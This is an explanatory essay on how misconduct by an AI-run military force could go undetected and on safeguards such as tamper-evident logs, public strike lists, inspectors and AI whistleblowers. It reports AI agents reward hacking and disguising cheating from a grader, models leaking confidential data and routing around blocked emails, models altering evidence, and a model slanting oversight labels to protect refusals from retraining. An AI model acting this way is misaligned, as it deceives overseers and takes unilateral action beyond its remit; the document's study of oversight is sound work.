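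In an AI-run force, the loosening might happen without anyone deciding on it. During the training of one model involved in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents made increasing attempts to get around the limits of their tasks. Staff established this trend only afterwards, by searching the company's records. If a targeting model drifted in a similar way, there would be no memo ordering the change for anyone to leak.

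Outsiders could miss an attack with no survivors altogether. They would have the best chance of detecting a massacre on land. Researchers at Yale University used satellite images of El Fasher to identify objects the size of human bodies and patches of discoloured ground. An attack on three people in a boat or a desert camp would leave nothing comparable. Relatives might report them missing, but, as with the crew of the Fiorella, that is weak evidence of who attacked them. Today a drone crew or an analyst would know about such an attack. An AI-run force might have only a log entry, and investigators would need to know that the attack had happened before they could request that entry.

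**Falsified reports to commanders.** Victims never see a force's internal reports, so they cannot tell when one is false. Outsiders can expose a false report if the force repeats its claims in public, as the Israeli army did with its soldiers' claim that the ambulances near Rafah had no lights on. They could not have exposed the false reports about the secret bombing of Cambodia this way, because the Pentagon did not publish each mission's coordinates.

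Commanders could use an outside alarm to check what the software reports. If it reported that a strike had killed four fighters while residents posted the names of four children, only the commanders would have both accounts and be able to see the conflict. This works only if they read the residents' posts and have enough staff to follow them up. We have some reason to expect false machine reports. The agents in the OpenAI tests tried hard to make cheating look legitimate to the automated marker, and a targeting system that earned a high score for clean strikes would have a similar incentive to report its strikes as clean.

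Outsiders might not detect a force being quietly prepared to obey a faction, a small group such as a president's inner circle or a few officers that plans to use the force for itself. Until the force acts, there are no victims to testify and no footage of attacks to geolocate. Reporters might notice contracts going to a loyal company or independent testers being dismissed. Satellite images could show drones gathering outside the capital, though that might leave only hours to respond. The loyalty itself would be in the software's training or instructions, which outsiders cannot inspect, so the force could look ordinary until it received the order.

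An alarm raised after a successful coup might also have nobody left to act on it. Every other alarm in this table depends on an authority that can overrule the force, such as a court, parliament or electorate, and the coup would remove or intimidate all of them. Insiders would therefore have to give warning while the faction was still preparing. The people best placed to do so would be the developers and maintainers who noticed an unexplained update or an instruction to stop keeping logs. A faction that knew this would try to keep their number very small.

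## What could be built to cover what outsiders cannot see?

In an AI-run force, much of the information hidden from outsiders, such as an old map entry or a changed targeting rule, would be in the force's own computers. Six measures could give outsiders some of this information or partly make up for its absence. None depends on a soldier choosing to speak, but a government would have to adopt them.

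| Measure | Tasks it would mainly serve | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log of targeting decisions, lodged with an outside body | Explaining, attributing | The technology, in civilian use |
| Legal duty to publish strike times and places | Locating, attributing | Confidential notices to some legislators |
| Inspectors with access to the log | Explaining, getting a response | Committees and inspectors with limited access |
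| Marks that tie munitions and drones to their owner | Attributing | Serial numbers on some parts |
| Guaranteed public access to satellite images | Locating, detecting large attacks | Free but coarse images |
| Claims channel with a duty to answer | Detecting, getting a response | Partial schemes that depend on the force's goodwill |

For armed forces, the outside log, the marking scheme, the image guarantee and a public list of every strike are only ideas. Inspectors and claims offices exist, but with much weaker powers than proposed.

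### A log that shows later changes

An AI-run force could record each targeting decision in a tamper-evident log, in which each entry includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous one. Investigators compute similar hashes for saved videos.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the entry before | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:10, drone 12 fires at a car | None | 4c1 |
| 2 | 06:25, drone 7 fires at a warehouse | 4c1 | a90 |
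| 3 | 06:40, drone 12 fires at a bridge | a90 | 7e5 |

If an officer later changes "car" to "rocket launcher", the first entry's fingerprint changes, say to b28, but the second entry still contains 4c1. If the officer corrects the second entry, its fingerprint changes too and no longer matches the one recorded in the third, and so on to the end of the log.

A computer could rewrite the whole chain in seconds, so the log offers little protection if the force holds the only copy. The force would have to send the newest fingerprint to an outside body, such as a court, perhaps every hour. If the court holds 7e5, it can tell that a log with a different ending is not the original. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the targets, so the force could send it during a battle. The court would also need an encrypted copy of the entries, since the force could otherwise delete them.

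The log should cover software updates and rule changes as well as strikes. Inspectors could then take a fingerprint of the software on a drone and check that it matches the fingerprint of the approved version. This would show whether someone had secretly replaced the software, but not whether a faction had hidden a loyalty in the approved version during training.

**A tamper-evident log cannot reveal that an entry was false when written or was never made.** If software recorded four children as four fighters, the log would preserve the error. Major Knight's false reports on Cambodia would have passed every check for tampering. Inspectors might find missing entries by counting weapons. If a base received 40 missiles and has 31 left, the log should contain nine launches. The count would not help them decide whether those entries were true.

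Civilian versions work partly because skipping the log has consequences. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Major browsers reject a certificate that has no proof of logging, so a forger has to leave a public trace for the certificate to work. A weapon could similarly be built not to fire until it received a receipt from the log. Commanders would probably object, because a drone that had lost its radio link couldn't get a receipt and so couldn't fire.

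Armed forces have accepted the need for records, but none has publicly said that it lodges them with a body outside its control. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted investigators to be able to re-create an unlawful attack from audit trails, and warned that this would be costly. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) called for records that government could audit and, where appropriate, the public could see. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a design for an AI system that helps guard a military camp and logs every report and every click its users make.

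### A public list of strikes

A law could require a military force to publish the time and coordinates of each strike after a delay of, say, a week. With such a law, the residents of Hawija could have learned within days that the bombs were Dutch, instead of more than four years later. People who found an unlisted crater would know that another force was responsible or that the list was incomplete.

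The United States requires confidential notice to Congress of some attacks. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that gives the defence secretary 48 hours to notify the congressional defence committees of a sensitive military operation, a category that mainly covers attempts to kill or capture particular people. Cyber operations require only a quarterly briefing.

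Public reporting has been less stable. In 2016 President Obama ordered annual public totals of strikes and deaths outside the main war zones, and President Trump cancelled the requirement in 2019. Totals are also hard to check. Airwars disputed the United States' declaration that its military actions in 2022 had killed no civilians, but a total of zero does not identify any strike for investigators to examine.

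The security objection is weaker for a delayed list than for live information, because people who have been bombed usually know where the bombs fell. A list could still expose an ally that wanted to keep its role secret or a source who had identified the target. A government would probably exempt special forces for these reasons, and could then move its most doubtful attacks into the exempt category. The military could also leave out a strike in the desert or at sea, where nobody would find a crater.

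### Inspectors who can open the log

Inspectors could check a sample of the public list against the log to look for errors that had not yet killed anyone. If a force had out-of-date information on ten of its 1,000 listed targets, inspectors who checked 300 at random against recent satellite images would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one target were out of date, as may have been the case with Minab, the chance would be 30 per cent, so sampling is much better at exposing a bad process than at saving a particular school.

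The main obstacle is legal. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an attack that might affect civilian infrastructure. They examined whether committees in six democracies could lawfully receive the notice.

| Country | What the committee may see of a current operation |
|---|---|
| United States | Notice of covert intelligence operations, but only quarterly briefings on military cyber operations, which go to other committees |
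| Britain | Nothing while the operation continues, and the prime minister has a say in whether it has ended |
| Australia | Nothing, even afterwards |
| France | Nothing about the operation or the government's instructions for it |
| Germany | Information on the intelligence services, but not on the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | No legal right to classified briefings |

They concluded that at most one of the six, the American system, could receive such a notice. Three copies of a language model that coded the same laws separately also found exactly one, but copies of one model are hardly independent of each other. The study covers cyber weapons, and the rules for drones and missiles may differ.

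Canada, which was not among the six, offers a possible compromise. A minister can stop its committee from reviewing a current operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would also require the government to hand over the record at the start. They would tie this duty to the authorisation, because a government could evade a duty that began only when it made some internal finding.

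They would also let the committee question the staff who reviewed the weapon. A false summary is easy to write, but several people would find it hard to keep up the same lie under repeated questioning. Nobody has tested this check directly on secret operations, and it would be weaker in an AI-run force with hardly any staff to question.

Governments can also remove inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. The office still criticised the Pentagon's staff cuts in 2026, but an inspector the president can dismiss has a reason to be cautious. A faction that had taken control of the government could close the office.

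### Marks on munitions and drones

A marking rule would require manufacturers to put a code on many small parts of each weapon, so that some codes survive the explosion. An outside registry would record which force owned each code. Investigators at Minab had to rely on whatever contract number survived on a fragment. A registry would help most when several forces use the same weapon, as with Russian, Iranian and American Shahed-type drones.

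Similar schemes exist for other purposes. Many Taser stun guns scatter tiny tags printed with the cartridge's serial number when police officers fire them. Switzerland requires manufacturers to mix coded particles into explosives, and the United States requires most civilian drones to broadcast an identity signal. In 2005, United Nations members agreed to mark small arms to make them traceable, but the agreement is not legally binding and does not cover ammunition.

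A force could defeat the scheme by removing the marks or buying weapons from a country that did not use them. An enemy could plant a marked fragment, so investigators would still need to establish where it had fallen. Armed forces would worry that the codes would reveal their suppliers and stocks. The registry could reduce that risk by releasing information only to authorised inquiries, and only about a particular fragment.

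### Guaranteed satellite images

A law could require the government to publish any request that companies withhold images, such as the one Planet accepted in 2026. It could also end each restriction after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Companies would have to keep all the images in the meantime, ideally with copies in several countries.

The European Union already gives away images from its Sentinel satellites, but each pixel in the sharpest ordinary pictures covers 10 metres, so a house may fill only one or two pixels. Under nonbinding United Nations principles adopted in 1986, governments should have access to images of their own territory at reasonable cost, but the principles do not extend this right to residents or reporters.

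Even a strong law could not make a company photograph a particular village. A government that is the company's largest customer could ask it to point its satellites elsewhere, or could buy up its imaging capacity, as the Pentagon did in 2001.

### Claims that must get an answer

A survivor or a monitoring group could file a claim with a date, a place and any evidence, and the military would have to reply by a deadline with reasons. If it rejected the claim, the claimant could appeal to someone outside the military. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues propose much of this for Britain. They want the defence ministry to publish its criteria for a credible allegation and keep claimants informed, and they want a statutory redress scheme that does not burden victims with difficult procedures.

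Existing schemes are narrower. The US Foreign Claims Act lets foreigners claim for damage by American forces but excludes harm from combat, and the military decides whether to make condolence payments. Victims sometimes have to go to court instead. Airwars notes that a Dutch court ruled that a 2007 bombing in Afghanistan, which killed at least 11 civilians, was unlawful.

Claims would be much more useful if inspectors could match them with log entries, because any conflict between them would show where to look. The force could still make the claims channel useless with slow or standard replies, and an AI-run force could produce thousands of polite rejections a day with almost no effort. Survivors may also be afraid to give their names and addresses to the force that bombed them, so a neutral organisation might have to collect the claims. An attack that left no relatives or witnesses would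 produce no claim.

### AI systems that report wrongdoing

The AI systems in an AI-run force would have access to the video and the orders, so they might report what no person saw. Without someone or something to report it, misconduct could become easier. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, cites earlier experiments suggesting that people request profitable misconduct more readily from AI agents than from human agents, and that AI agents comply more readily.

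Developers have found that models sometimes report wrongdoing without being asked. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional drug company and found that managers planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from a trial. The model emailed US regulators and copied in ProPublica. Its instructions had told it to "act boldly" in service of its values, so the email was hardly spontaneous. Willison got a similar report when he ran a public test with staged drug-trial fraud.

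Such leaks were rare in later tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on a story in which an AI company publishes a misleading safety result and its leaders dismiss the model's concerns. The models sent confidential information outside the company in nine of 260 runs (20 per model), and no model did so more than three times. The rates depend heavily on the story, which the researchers had adjusted to provoke particular models.

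In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 found its emails to outside auditors blocked, so it gave a nervous employee the evidence and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. Lynch and colleagues classed this as a failure, although the model's concern was legitimate and a human employee might have been praised for doing the same. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) wrote that the findings raised questions about people's ability to control AI.

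Models also help conceal wrongdoing. In another of the 2026 tests, the founder of a failing company asked for help with files that recorded a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. In all 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 altered records that could serve as evidence. Grok 4.3 did so in 19 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. GPT-5.5 altered records in 13 runs, but in one run it warned the investors against the founder's wishes. A military force that used models to keep its records would have to worry that they might alter evidence or alert outsiders against its wishes.

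In the closest published test to a military case, a model was asked to edit an email to investors from a company in Myanmar whose main client uses its product for mass surveillance and targeting. *Why did my model do that* reports that the model sometimes added its concerns, sometimes refused and sometimes improved the email without comment.

Developers discourage models from reporting on their own initiative. In its published rules, OpenAI tells its models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Anthropic, in rules reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), tells Claude to avoid drastic unilateral action but to report unsafe behaviour by other AI systems to appropriate people if asked. A government could use that exception by telling its military AI systems to report to an inspector.

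*AIs as Whistleblowers*, a blog post about AI companies, argues for approved channels of this kind because human staff may lose sight of the detailed work as AI takes it over. *Whistleblowing and the machine* sketches a procedure in which reports go first to the organisation's compliance staff, and reach an independent auditor or regulator only if the case is urgent or the first stage fails. In an armed force, reporting internally first might warn the people responsible for the harm.

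False alarms are a serious problem because most strikes would probably be lawful. Suppose one strike in 1,000 is unlawful, and the reporter flags 90 per cent of unlawful strikes and 1 per cent of lawful ones. In 1,000 strikes it would raise about 11 alarms, ten of them false. Inspectors could probably examine all 11. If it flagged 10 per cent of lawful strikes instead, they would have about 100 false alarms for each real one and might stop reading them.

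The reporter could also be manipulated. An enemy could plant evidence to make it halt a lawful attack or disclose secret plans, and an officer could use it against a rival. Anthropic warned in 2025 that such reporting might misfire if a model had incomplete or misleading information.

The hardest problem is that the force would control the reporter. The force could retrain the reporter, block its messages or decide which data it received. A law against retaliation would deter the force only if outsiders could tell when it had retaliated. If the reporter were a copy of the targeting model, it would probably make the same mistakes.

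An outside body could avoid some of this by running a different model on the tamper-evident log. Humans would still need to check its reports, because AI reviewers can slant their findings. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI had obeyed its operator in cases where it had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases when told that an honest label would help train such refusals out of future models. The figure fell to 16.7 per cent when the researchers reversed the consequence. Stricter definitions cut it to 6.7 per cent, but the model then failed to give a usable label about three-quarters of the time, mostly because it declined to choose.
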